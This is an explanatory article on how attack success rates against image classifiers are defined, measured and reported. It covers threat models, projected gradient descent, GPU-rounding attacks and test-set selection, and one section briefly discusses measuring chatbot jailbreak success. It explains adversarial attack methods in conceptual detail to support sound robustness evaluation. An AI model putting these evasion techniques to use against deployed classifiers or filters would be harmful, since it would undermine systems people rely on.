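# Attack success rates on image classifiers: why one number is not enough, and how to measure and report them

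## What an attack success rate measures

When someone deliberately alters images to make an image classifier mislabel them, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed. Researchers report it to show how well an attack works or how well a defence stops attacks. The rate is one count divided by another, but papers differ in what they include in each count and in what they let the attacker do, so the same system can have very different rates.

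### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a row of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the pixel's brightness in red, green and blue. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a widely used test collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, so it becomes 3,072 numbers. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using weights that its developers fitted on labelled pictures, and produces one score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Most networks also convert the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities, but the conversion never changes which class comes first. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so one trained on CIFAR-10 gives one of the ten labels even to static,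 a blank wall or a doctored photograph.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could change a network's label for a picture by altering the pixels so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The network AlexNet labelled a varied set of pictures correctly, but labelled the altered copy of every one an ostrich. Random changes do far less harm. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still labelled 51% correctly. Carefully chosen changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

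*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this to the direction of the change. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs. An attacker who changes each input by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 8/255 of the brightness range (about 3%), the score rises by 0.96. No single pixel changes much, but every change raises the score. Random noise of the same size raises the score at some inputs and lowers it at about as many others, so the effects mostly cancel. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the paper argues that they behave enough like one for the same attack to work.

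NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this kind of attack as evasion, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning, which an ASR for evasion does not measure.

### What the attacker may do

A success rate needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that the threat model is part of the defence, because without one no experiment could fairly disprove the defence's claims.

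An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For example, somebody trying to get a pornographic picture past a filter wants only the label "safe". The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the network's structure and weights and knows about any defence, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit pictures and see the scores or labels returned. A black-box attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they work on the real one.

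The third part is the perturbation budget, the largest change to an image that the attacker may make. The usual budget limits every pixel value separately:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one. Image files commonly store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight steps. A value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and every other value in the image may move as far. Another common budget, ℓ2, limits the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Its scale is different, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture moves each value by only 2.3 steps, although an attacker may instead concentrate the change in a few pixels.

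There has to be a limit on how much an attacker can change an image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which would fool any classifier. A small limit, or budget, is a rough stand-in for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing. Carlini and his co-authors call such budgets a highly limited model of real threats, but defend their use because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

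### How a gradient attack searches

A CIFAR-10 picture has far too many permitted alterations for anyone to try them all, but a white-box attacker can use the network's own calculations to guide the search. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the true class a high probability and large when it does not. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. In training, developers instead adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

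Goodfellow and his co-authors did this in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard test, repeats the step:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change that fits the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
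4. Pull back any value that has gone beyond the budget or left the valid brightness range. This is the "projection".
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with *L* for the loss, *y* for the true label and Π for the pulling back:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Suppose the budget is eight brightness levels and α is two. A pixel whose original value is 100 and that starts the search at 103 might move to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection would return it to 108. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the label they want. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a typical recent set-up with 20 rounds, α at a quarter of the budget, and three random starts per picture, and counted the start that gave the worst result for the classifier.

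An attack can miss changes that would fool the classifier. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven rounds of PGD and 45.8% under twenty rounds, all with the same budget. The success rate that a tester measures on a set of pictures is therefore a lower bound, because a better search within the budget might have made the classifier mislabel more of them.

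### One experiment, four percentages

Let *N* be the number of test images, *C* the number that the classifier gets right before the attack, and *R* the number of those that it still gets right afterwards. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{R}{N}$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{C-R}{C} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define the untargeted ASR this way, using only the images the classifier got right before the attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that this restriction separates the effect of the attack from mistakes the classifier makes anyway. The second form of the ASR formula assumes that any image misclassified before the attack is still counted as wrong afterwards. If a tester instead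 attacks every image and then counts all the correct answers, a few of the initial mistakes may become correct by chance, and the two forms will differ slightly.

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 190 of those correctly after it. The attack caused the classifier to mislabel 760 images, and another 50 were already mislabeled.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
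|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 190 / 1,000 | 19% |
| Attack success rate | 760 / 950 | 80% |
| Error rate under attack | 810 / 1,000 | 81% |
| Drop in accuracy | 95% − 19% | 76 percentage points |

An operator who wants to know how often the labels will be right when every incoming image is under this attack needs the 19% accuracy. The 81% error rate is 100% minus that accuracy, and it includes the 50 images that the classifier mislabels even without an attack. The harm added by the attack is the drop in accuracy, which is 76 more wrong labels per hundred images. The ASR measures how likely the attacker is to make the classifier mislabel an image that it would otherwise label correctly.

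In this example, confusing the ASR of 80% with the error rate of 81% hardly matters. The gap between them equals (1 − clean accuracy) × (1 − ASR), or 0.05 × 0.20, which is one point. It can be much larger with a weaker classifier, as the published results below show. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies for networks that had adversarial training, meaning training on altered pictures with their correct labels. These networks were all tested on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, at a budget of 4/255. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a small network, ResNet-18, on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Both teams used AutoAttack, a ready-made suite of attacks. The last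 three columns below are calculated from the first two.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR | Error rate under attack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95.0% | 19.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 76.0 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 79.7% | 62.3% | 21.8% | 37.7% | 17.4 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 71.0% | 42.2% | 40.6% | 57.8% | 28.8 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 25.7% | 17.0% | 33.8% | 83.0% | 8.7 |

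The images and budgets differ between datasets, so the table can't be used to rank all four classifiers, but it does show that the measures can differ widely. The invented classifier and the Tiny-ImageNet classifier have nearly the same robust accuracy, yet the attack succeeds on 80% of the images the invented classifier got right and 34% of those the Tiny-ImageNet classifier got right. Their robust accuracy is still similar because the Tiny-ImageNet classifier got few images right before the attack.

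ASR and accuracy under attack can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Wei and colleagues compared several recipes for adversarial training on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Under attack, a ResNet-18 trained with the recipe PIFGSM classified 32.66% of all test images correctly, and one trained with JITTER classified 29.22% correctly. But the ASR was also higher against the PIFGSM network, at 35.12% compared with 29.33%. That network's clean accuracy was nine points higher, and many of the extra images it got right were probably borderline cases that an attacker can easily get misclassified, which would explain its higher ASR. It is still the better choice for anyone who has to rely on the labels during an attack.

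A low ASR can therefore mean very little on its own. Mądry and colleagues found that training against PGD made some networks that were too small for the task give every picture the same label. On a test with ten equally common classes, such a network has a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 0%, because no change to the picture can change the label. A report therefore has to give clean accuracy alongside the ASR. Readers can work out any one of clean accuracy, robust accuracy and ASR from the other two, unless one of the accuracies is zero.

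Authors use the name ASR for different calculations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a share of the whole test set. On that base, the invented experiment has an ASR of 81% if the 50 early mistakes count as successes, as they do when any wrong label within the budget counts, and 76% if only the 760 spoiled images count. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also divides by the whole set, but only after removing every image that any of the systems under comparison got wrong. For a single classifier, this is the same as dividing by the initially correct images, so the ASR is 80%. From here on, ASR means the share of initially correct images that the attack spoils, unless the text gives another base.

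Even with a clear base, the 80% in the example is incomplete, because the tester didn't report the budget, name the attack or explain how they picked the 1,000 images. A longer search might have left 100 images correctly classified instead of 190. If the classifier uses random numbers as it runs, repeating the test might leave 230. Readers need to know how the test was run before they can use any of these percentages to judge a system's security.

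## How testing a classifier differs from testing ordinary software

People who test ordinary software usually report bugs, while people who test classifiers report percentages, because nobody can work out in advance which pictures a classifier will get wrong. Testers have to try many pictures and count the errors. A common explanation is that AI models are "probabilistic" and software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, but this is mostly wrong for image classifiers. A trained classifier normally returns the same label every time it receives the same pixels, and some attacks on ordinary software succeed only once in thousands of tries.

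### The same pixels normally get the same label

After training, a classifier's weights no longer change, and it uses no random numbers to turn pixels into a label. Some networks do use random numbers during training, for example with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Developers normally turn dropout off before using the network, but a tester who forgets may see labels change from one run to the next.

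The scores cause much of the confusion because they look like probabilities. If a classifier gives a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", it will answer "cat" every time because 0.9 is the larger number, not "dog" one time in ten. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the labels will be right across a large group of different pictures with a top score of 0.9.

A high score doesn't mean a picture is hard to attack, either. In the best-known example, from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with a score of 57.7%. After a change too small to see, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with a score of 99.3%.

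If the classifier in the invented experiment above is deterministic, the 760 successful pictures work every time and the other 190 never do. The attack success rate of 80% is therefore the share of altered pictures that work, not the chance that a given picture works on each try. An attacker can reliably reuse any of the 760 but gains nothing by resending one of the 190.

### Attacks on ordinary software can depend on chance

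Many software exploits work only if the attacker gets the timing right. For example, a program might check that a user may open a file and then open it a moment later. An attacker who swaps the file between the two steps gets past the check. Programmers call this a race condition. Project Zero's *Windows Exploitation Techniques* (2025), from Google's security research team, explains that the gap between the two steps is usually extremely short. An attacker can sometimes rerun the exploit until it hits the gap, but may get only one chance.

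A flaw in OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, shows how many tries this can take. The server gives each client 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, an alarm routine interrupts whatever the server is doing for that client. In the affected versions, this routine called functions that are unsafe to run in the middle of certain other operations, such as reserving memory. If the interruption came at exactly the wrong moment, an attacker could take full control of the server without a password.

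The security company Qualys reports in its advisory on the flaw, *regreSSHion* (2024), that its researchers needed about 10,000 tries on average to hit that moment. The server accepted 100 connections every 120 seconds, so this took three to four hours. The researchers also had to guess a memory address and got it right only half the time, so taking over a server took six to eight hours on average. The OpenSSH release notes (2024) give the same duration for laboratory tests on 32-bit Linux. Against a much older version, Qualys also needed about 10,000 tries, but they took around a week because that server accepted only ten connections every ten minutes.

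Each try had about a 0.01% chance of hitting the right moment. A tester who made 100 tries would almost certainly have seen them all fail and might have reported a success rate of zero, even though an attacker could have taken over the server within a working day. Readers can learn little about security from the success rate per try unless they also know how many tries an attacker can make.

Chance also affects the search for software bugs. A fuzzer feeds a program randomly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, compared two fuzzers, AFL and the newer AFLFast, on a small program called nm. In one pair of runs, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. But over 30 runs each, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so comparing single runs could have favored the wrong fuzzer.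 Of the 32 fuzzing papers they reviewed, 17 didn't give the number of runs.

They recommended repeated runs and statistical tests, but *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel et al., 2024) reviewed 150 later papers and found that many ignored existing guidelines on statistical tests.

Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, doesn't make a fuzzer's runs repeatable. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* (2026), fixed the seed and repeated a 23-hour run about a hundred times on the database program SQLite. The fuzzer tried 47 million inputs in the slowest run and 640 million in the fastest. Small differences in timing changed which inputs it chose next, so the runs diverged. Even deterministic code can therefore give very different test results from one run to the next.

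### What does differ: no full specification and no line to patch

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, and other people can read them. If a program rejects every file name longer than 255 characters before copying it, a reader can see that the check covers all longer names, including untested ones. A classifier's developers choose a network design and a training method instead of writing rules, and training sets the network's weights. Even a small network like ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and nobody can tell from reading them how the network will label a new picture.

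Testing every picture is impossible too. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. The standard test set has 10,000 pictures. Testers can only measure how often the classifier is right on a sample and infer how often it will be right on similar pictures. Attackers look for pictures unlike the sample, so high accuracy on the sample does not rule out many successful attacks.

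A classifier also lacks a full specification, meaning a complete statement of the right output for every input. Such a statement is easy to write for a program that sorts a list, because the output must contain the same items in order. Nobody has a similar rule for which arrangements of pixels are cats. Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, use a definition under which a vulnerability lets somebody violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". For a classifier, that policy is mostly the implicit rule that the label should be the one a careful person would give. A perturbation budget makes a small part of the policy explicit, for instance by requiring that the label stay the same when no pixel value moves by more than eight levels. That requirement covers only pictures close to ones that somebody has already labelled.

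This difference is one of degree, since much ordinary software has no complete written specification either. But its testers can usually recognise a failure, such as a crash or a login without a password, and developers can often trace it to a cause. The OpenSSH flaw came from a single change in October 2020, which accidentally removed an instruction that had kept the unsafe code out of the alarm routine. Version 9.8 fixed the flaw, and the old attack will not work against it however many times it is repeated.

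A single software fix can also stop many bad inputs. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 inputs that crashed a program called cxxfilt, all of which a common sorting method counted as different. When they applied the developers' later fixes one by one, nine fixes stopped all the crashes.

The 760 successful pictures in the invented experiment have no such short list of causes. The developers can add them to the training data and train again, but this changes weights that affect every other picture. Some of the 760 may still fool the new network, and pictures that were safe before may not be. The only way to find out is to attack the new network and measure again. (The code around a classifier, such as the part that opens image files, can have ordinary bugs, and developers can patch those in the ordinary way.)

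CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, ran into this problem when it published a note on misclassification attacks in March 2020. Its notes usually name a product and the update to install. Note VU#425163 instead describes "a vulnerability in the algorithm", meaning the standard way of training neural networks by following gradients. It lists no vendors, and the fields for rating severity are blank, so its score of zero does not mean the flaw is harmless.

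The note says its authors know of no specific practical solution. They recommend adversarial training, which makes attacks much harder but offers no guarantee, along with the usual practice of adding other protections rather than relying on one tool. They also warn that altering images before classification or hiding the gradient does not work against an attacker who knows about the defense.

The note's claim that an attacker who can interact with such a system can always fool it is too strong. Mądry and colleagues found networks that can't be fooled because they give every picture the same label, which also makes them useless. The published results in the previous section fit a weaker claim, because even after adversarial training, the networks in the first comparison lost between a fifth and two fifths of their correct labels under attack.

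Spring and Householder, who co-wrote the note with others, later asked what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, the catalogue numbers that identify publicly known software flaws. The OpenSSH flaw's number, CVE-2024-6387, comes with a list of affected versions and a safe version. A classifier's developers can also offer a new version, but they can usually describe the improvement only as a lower success rate under particular attacks.

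### Where chance enters a classifier test

Although the classifier itself is normally deterministic, the result of a test can still vary for several reasons.

The first is the choice of test images. The invented experiment used 1,000 pictures, and another 1,000 from the same source might have given a success rate of 78% or 82% instead of 80%. The new set would have happened to contain fewer or more pictures that are easy to attack, while the classifier's behavior stayed the same.

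The training seed also matters, because it sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the training pictures. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds end up with different weights and make different mistakes, so a result for one may not hold for the other. An attacker cannot exploit this variation by trying again, because the network in use stays the same until its operator replaces it.

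Attacks often use random numbers too. Projected gradient descent may find a successful alteration from one random start and fail from another, which is why Durgule used three starts. Randomness affects whether the attack finds an altered picture that works, but once the attacker has a file that fools a deterministic classifier, that file will fool it every time.

Randomised defences, however, can give the same file different labels, because they draw fresh random numbers for every submission. Diffusion purification, for example, adds random noise to each picture and removes it with a generative model before classification. If the system mislabels an altered picture in 30 of 100 submissions, the picture's per-image success probability is about 0.3, and an attacker who fails once can send the same file again.

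When an attacker shows a camera a printed picture, the lighting, focus and angle vary from one photograph to the next. Each photograph therefore gives the classifier slightly different pixels, and a print that fools the classifier in one photograph may fail in another.

Multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text and write out an answer, often choose their words at random. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program around it draws one word according to those probabilities. If "safe" has a probability of 0.9 and "unsafe" 0.1, the program will pick "unsafe" about one time in ten. The common statement about probabilistic AI is right in this case. Many systems have a setting, usually called temperature, that can be set to zero to make the program always take the most probable word. This removes the random draw, though the answers may still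 vary slightly because of the hardware.

### Rounding on graphics processors

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But if it first adds the two 0.4s to get 0.8, and then adds 1,000, it rounds the total to 1,001. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks, do thousands of additions at once. In some operations, they add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order can change between runs even with the same input and weights.

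The effect is tiny, but it can change a label when the two highest scores are nearly equal. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) first tested a linear classifier that adds up 1,000 weighted inputs and uses the total to choose between two classes. They used inputs exactly on the boundary, where the total should be zero. Over 1,000 identical runs, the total varied by up to about 0.9 billionths in either direction, which was enough to change the label. Some changes could be as rare as one in a thousand runs. Once they moved an input about 2.4 billionths away from the boundary, no order of addition changed its label.

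They then tested graph neural networks, which label items connected by links, such as research papers that cite one another. They trained 100 copies of one network and ran each 10,000 times. Ordinary variation in the order of the additions hardly changed average accuracy compared with a fixed order.

The effect mattered more when the researchers exploited it on purpose. They ran other calculations on the same GPU and adjusted the size of those calculations until the changed order of addition pushed borderline items into the wrong class. They counted an attack as successful if the wrong label appeared in at least 75% of 1,000 runs. They report that tests that ignore such effects can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%. The averages listed for the test they cite show a slightly smaller drop, from 316 to 303 correct labels out of 500, which is a relative drop of 4.1%, or 2.6 percentage points.

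The paper argues that its findings extend to other kinds of network, but its experiments included no image classifiers. The graph software it used adds numbers in an unpredictable order by default, and an image classifier may use few such operations or none. The 4.6% figure is therefore not a valid correction to an image classifier's attack success rate. The experiment does show that a tester may need to consider whether an attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the model.

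Results can also depend on the hardware set-up without being random. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, studied six models that generate pictures from text. When they repeated a run exactly, they got the same picture, down to the last bit. But GPUs usually process several requests together in a batch, and this often changed the result. With Emu3.5, all 100 test pictures differed when generated in a batch rather than alone. Batching did not affect HiDream-O1 at two of the three levels of numerical precision tested. Changing the type of GPU could alter pictures about as much as batching did.

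An image classifier should be much less sensitive than a picture generator to rounding differences between GPUs. A generator builds its output over many steps, so a small early difference can grow, whereas a classifier makes one pass and returns one label. Most pictures are too far from a decision boundary for rounding to change their label. Attacked pictures are more likely to be near a boundary, especially if the attack stops as soon as the label changes. A tester who saves such a picture and later runs it on another GPU may find that it no longer fools the classifier.

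Rounding matters more during training, because each step builds on the last. Conde and colleagues cite Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single bit in a network's starting weights led to a very different final network. So training twice with the same seed may still produce different networks.

### How to find out what is varying

A tester can check whether a system's answers vary by sending it the same file many times, then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

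1. Save an altered picture in a format that keeps every pixel value, such as PNG. JPEG compression changes pixels and may undo the attack. Check that the saved file still fools the classifier, because saving it rounds the brightness values to whole levels.
2. Submit that file 100 times on the same machine, with no other pictures in the batch. Leave any randomised defence running as it would in normal use. Record the label each time, and the scores to as many digits as the system gives.
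3. Repeat this with an unaltered picture and with an altered one whose top two scores are nearly equal, since rounding is most likely to change the label there.
4. Change one item in the table below, keep the rest fixed, and compare the results.

If all 100 labels and scores are identical, the system is probably deterministic in that set-up. If the labels agree but the scores differ in the last few digits, rounding is the likely cause. If the labels change often, the system probably uses a randomised defence or samples its answers. A remote service may also switch models during the test, so it helps to send the unaltered picture at regular intervals and watch for a lasting change in its scores.

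Getting the same label in 100 runs does not rule out rare changes. If a label changes once in 1,000 runs on average, 100 runs will show no change about nine times out of ten.

| What to change | What to keep fixed | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The other pictures in the batch, then the type of GPU | File, weights and all seeds | Rounding affects the result |
| The seed of the defence or of the answer sampling | File, weights, batch and GPU | The system's own random numbers affect it |
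| The seed of the attack | Original picture, weights and number of search steps | Some random starts work better than others |
| The photograph | Print, camera and classifier | Lighting, focus or angle affects it |
| The sample of test pictures | Classifier, attack and budget | Some samples are easier to attack |
| The training seed | Training data, network design and attack settings | The result depends on which trained network the tester used |

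For the rows on the batch, the GPU and the system's own random numbers, the tester should submit the same saved file each time. For the row on the attack's seed, the tester needs to run a new search from the original picture. For the training seed, the tester has to train another network and run the whole attack on it. Reusing the old altered pictures would instead measure how often pictures made to fool one network also fool another.

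## Choosing what counts as success and which images to attack

A tester who attacks 1,000 images usually wants to learn about the many others that the classifier will receive. The ASR on the sample is therefore an estimate, and the tester has to decide what it estimates before running the test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons go wrong at this step. They write about jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse), but most of the argument applies to images too.

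### Naming the quantity

In their account, four choices define the quantity behind an ASR:

1. The success criterion: which outputs count as a success.
2. The distribution of goals: the population of things an attacker might want, from which the test cases are a sample. For images, a goal is a picture to attack and sometimes a label to reach.
3. The conditions: what the attacker knows and may do.
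4. The aggregation rule: how the results of several attempts at one goal become a single success or failure.

For an image classifier *f* and one attempt per picture, these choices give a probability:

$$\alpha = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,s(f(A(x)),\,y)=1\,\big]$$

Here *D* is the population of pictures *x* with true labels *y*, *A* is the attack under the stated conditions, and *s* equals 1 when the resulting label counts as a success. The ASR from a test estimates α.

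Comparing two ASRs can show which system is safer, or which attack is better, if the ASRs meet two requirements. The quantities they estimate must be worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first requirement with a drug trial. It would be unfair to compare the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on an old one, even if the trial had more patients.

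Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to the chatbot Llama 2 13B, against 31% for an older method called GCG. But they sampled one answer per request for GCG and 392 for their own method, then had a scoring model pick the most promising of the 392. This is close to counting a request as a success if any of the 392 answers worked. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

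When a tester runs several attacks, the ASR also depends on how their results are combined. Suppose attack A succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and attack B succeeds on images 31 to 70. Each attack has an ASR of 40%, but at least one of them succeeds on 70% of the images. A report could give either number as the ASR, and a reader could not tell which without knowing the aggregation rule.

### Where images differ from chatbots

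Deciding whether an attack worked is easier for image classifiers than for chatbots. In jailbreaking research, another AI model often judges whether an answer is harmful, and it makes mistakes. If the judge accepts a share *h* of the real successes and a share *m* of the failures, the expected ASR is *h*α + *m*(1 − α), where α is the true rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two chatbots both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two chatbots.

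To check whether an attack on a classifier succeeded, a program only has to compare two labels. The result can still be wrong if the test set is mislabeled or if the attack changes what the picture shows. For example, an attacker allowed to make large enough changes could turn a handwritten 7 into a 1, and a classifier that then answered "1" would be right.

In both fields, the choice of test cases can make a success rate misleading. Chouldechova and her co-authors examined ten "harmful" requests that another team had written to test a ban on political uses. Only one was a request that would clearly have broken the policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Image test sets have a similar weakness, because researchers collected the pictures to test recognition. A success rate on CIFAR-10 includes attacks on pictures of frogs and deer, which may have nothing to do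 with what an attacker wants from a real system.

The account fits the attack itself least well, because the probability α describes one particular attack, while a defender usually wants to know for what share of pictures some permitted change would work. A test gives only a lower bound on that share, however many pictures it includes. A report should therefore state whether its ASR describes the named attack or is meant as a bound on all attacks within the budget.

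### Any wrong label or a chosen one

For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide the successes by the number of images the classifier first got right. For targeted attacks, they divide by the number of all images:

$$ \text{targeted ASR}=\frac{\text{images with the target label after}}{\text{all images}}$$

This formula can credit an attack with successes it did not cause. A network that labels every picture "cat" has an untargeted ASR of 0%. Suppose a tester uses ten equally common classes and picks a random wrong label as the target for each picture. The target will be "cat" for one in nine of the pictures that show something else. Those pictures make up 90% of the total, so the targeted ASR is 10%. Counting only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack removes these successes.

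The choice of target matters much more than the base. Dong and colleagues drew each target at random from all the wrong classes, which is a common method. Suppose an attacker can push each image into exactly three of the nine wrong classes. The untargeted ASR is 100%, but the targeted ASR is 33% with random targets and 0% if the tester always picks the hardest target. A targeted ASR therefore needs a note on how the tester chose the targets.

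To measure the risk from an attacker who needs a content filter to label an image "safe", a tester should use "safe" as the target label. An average over random target labels would mostly reflect labels that are useless to this attacker.

Many real attackers fall between the two cases, because several wrong labels would suit them, but not all. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and mistaking one terrier for another rarely has consequences. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) reports that many of the altered images received labels close in meaning to the correct one. A tester can allow for this by grouping the classes that lead to the same action and counting an attack as a success only when the label moves to another group.

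In the invented experiment from the first section, the attack caused errors on 760 of 950 pictures. If 600 of those pictures were given a wrong label from the same group as the correct one, counting only changes between groups lowers the success rate from 80% to about 17%. That is probably too low for an attacker who wants to cross between groups. An untargeted search tends to stop at whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, and some of the 600 pictures might have crossed if the attack had targeted a label in another group. The tester therefore has to rerun the attack with the new criterion, not just recount the old results.

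### Which pictures enter the test

Researchers who compare several classifiers often keep only the images that every classifier labels correctly, so that all are tested on the same set. Ozbulak and his co-authors did this with seven networks and were left with 19,025 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 38%.

Pictures that every classifier in a comparison gets right are easier than average to classify, and probably harder than average to attack. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 pictures right and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of them, for an ASR of 50%. The tester then adds a weaker classifier that gets only 500 of those 800 right, so only those 500 are counted. If the attack makes the first classifier misclassify 150 of them, that classifier's ASR drops to 30%, although neither the classifier nor the attack has changed. Rates on shared pictures can rank the classifiers within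 one study, but they shouldn't be compared with rates from a study of other classifiers.

Images also differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues altered images using each of seven networks and tested them on the other six, for 42 combinations. Averaged over three attacks, 585 images worked in fewer than five combinations and 1,743 worked in more than 25. The researchers also tried random noise and contrast changes within a large budget of 38/255. These changed the predicted label of 9,615 images, about half the set, on at least one network.

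They then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 pictures each. The lowest and highest success rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. For a rate near 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of about that size between the two most extreme of 10,000 samples. Two samples picked at random would typically differ by about two points.

Selecting easy or hard images, deliberately or by accident, is a bigger threat to a meaningful success rate than the chance variation from random sampling. Images were easier to attack when the network's second-highest probability was close to its highest, so someone could fill a test with easy or hard images without running any attack. Researchers have proposed using this gap to remove images at both extremes, which makes comparisons between attack methods more stable. This would be a mistake in a security test, because an attacker would want the easy images.

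### What the average leaves out

Reports usually give one average success rate over all the test images. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and criticised evaluations for relying on success rates and query counts while ignoring how success varies between images and tasks.

In their own tests, the Square Attack, which changes a picture at random and keeps the changes that help, fooled an undefended ImageNet network on about 35% of pictures with its first query. It had received no feedback by then and had only added random noise. An attack with an ASR of 50% on such a set may therefore have achieved little beyond what noise does. If it fooled the network on all 35 of every 100 pictures that noise can spoil, it succeeded on only 15 of the other 65, or 23%. Reporting the success rate of random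 noise at the same budget would let readers make this comparison.

The average also hides differences between classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared classes across 17 CIFAR-10 networks built to resist attack. The comparison used a measure computed without running attacks, based on how far the network's score for the true class exceeds its highest score for any other class. The researchers treated this measure as a lower bound on the change an attacker needs. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 networks and "dog" in the other four, probably because cats and dogs look alike in small pictures. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy under attack and found cats and deer the most vulnerable.

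The network with the highest average score may not score highest on its weakest class. In the results of Shah and colleagues, the network Augustin2020 had a slightly higher average score than the network Gowal_extra (0.488 against 0.480), but a lower score on cats, the weakest class for both (0.218 against 0.288).

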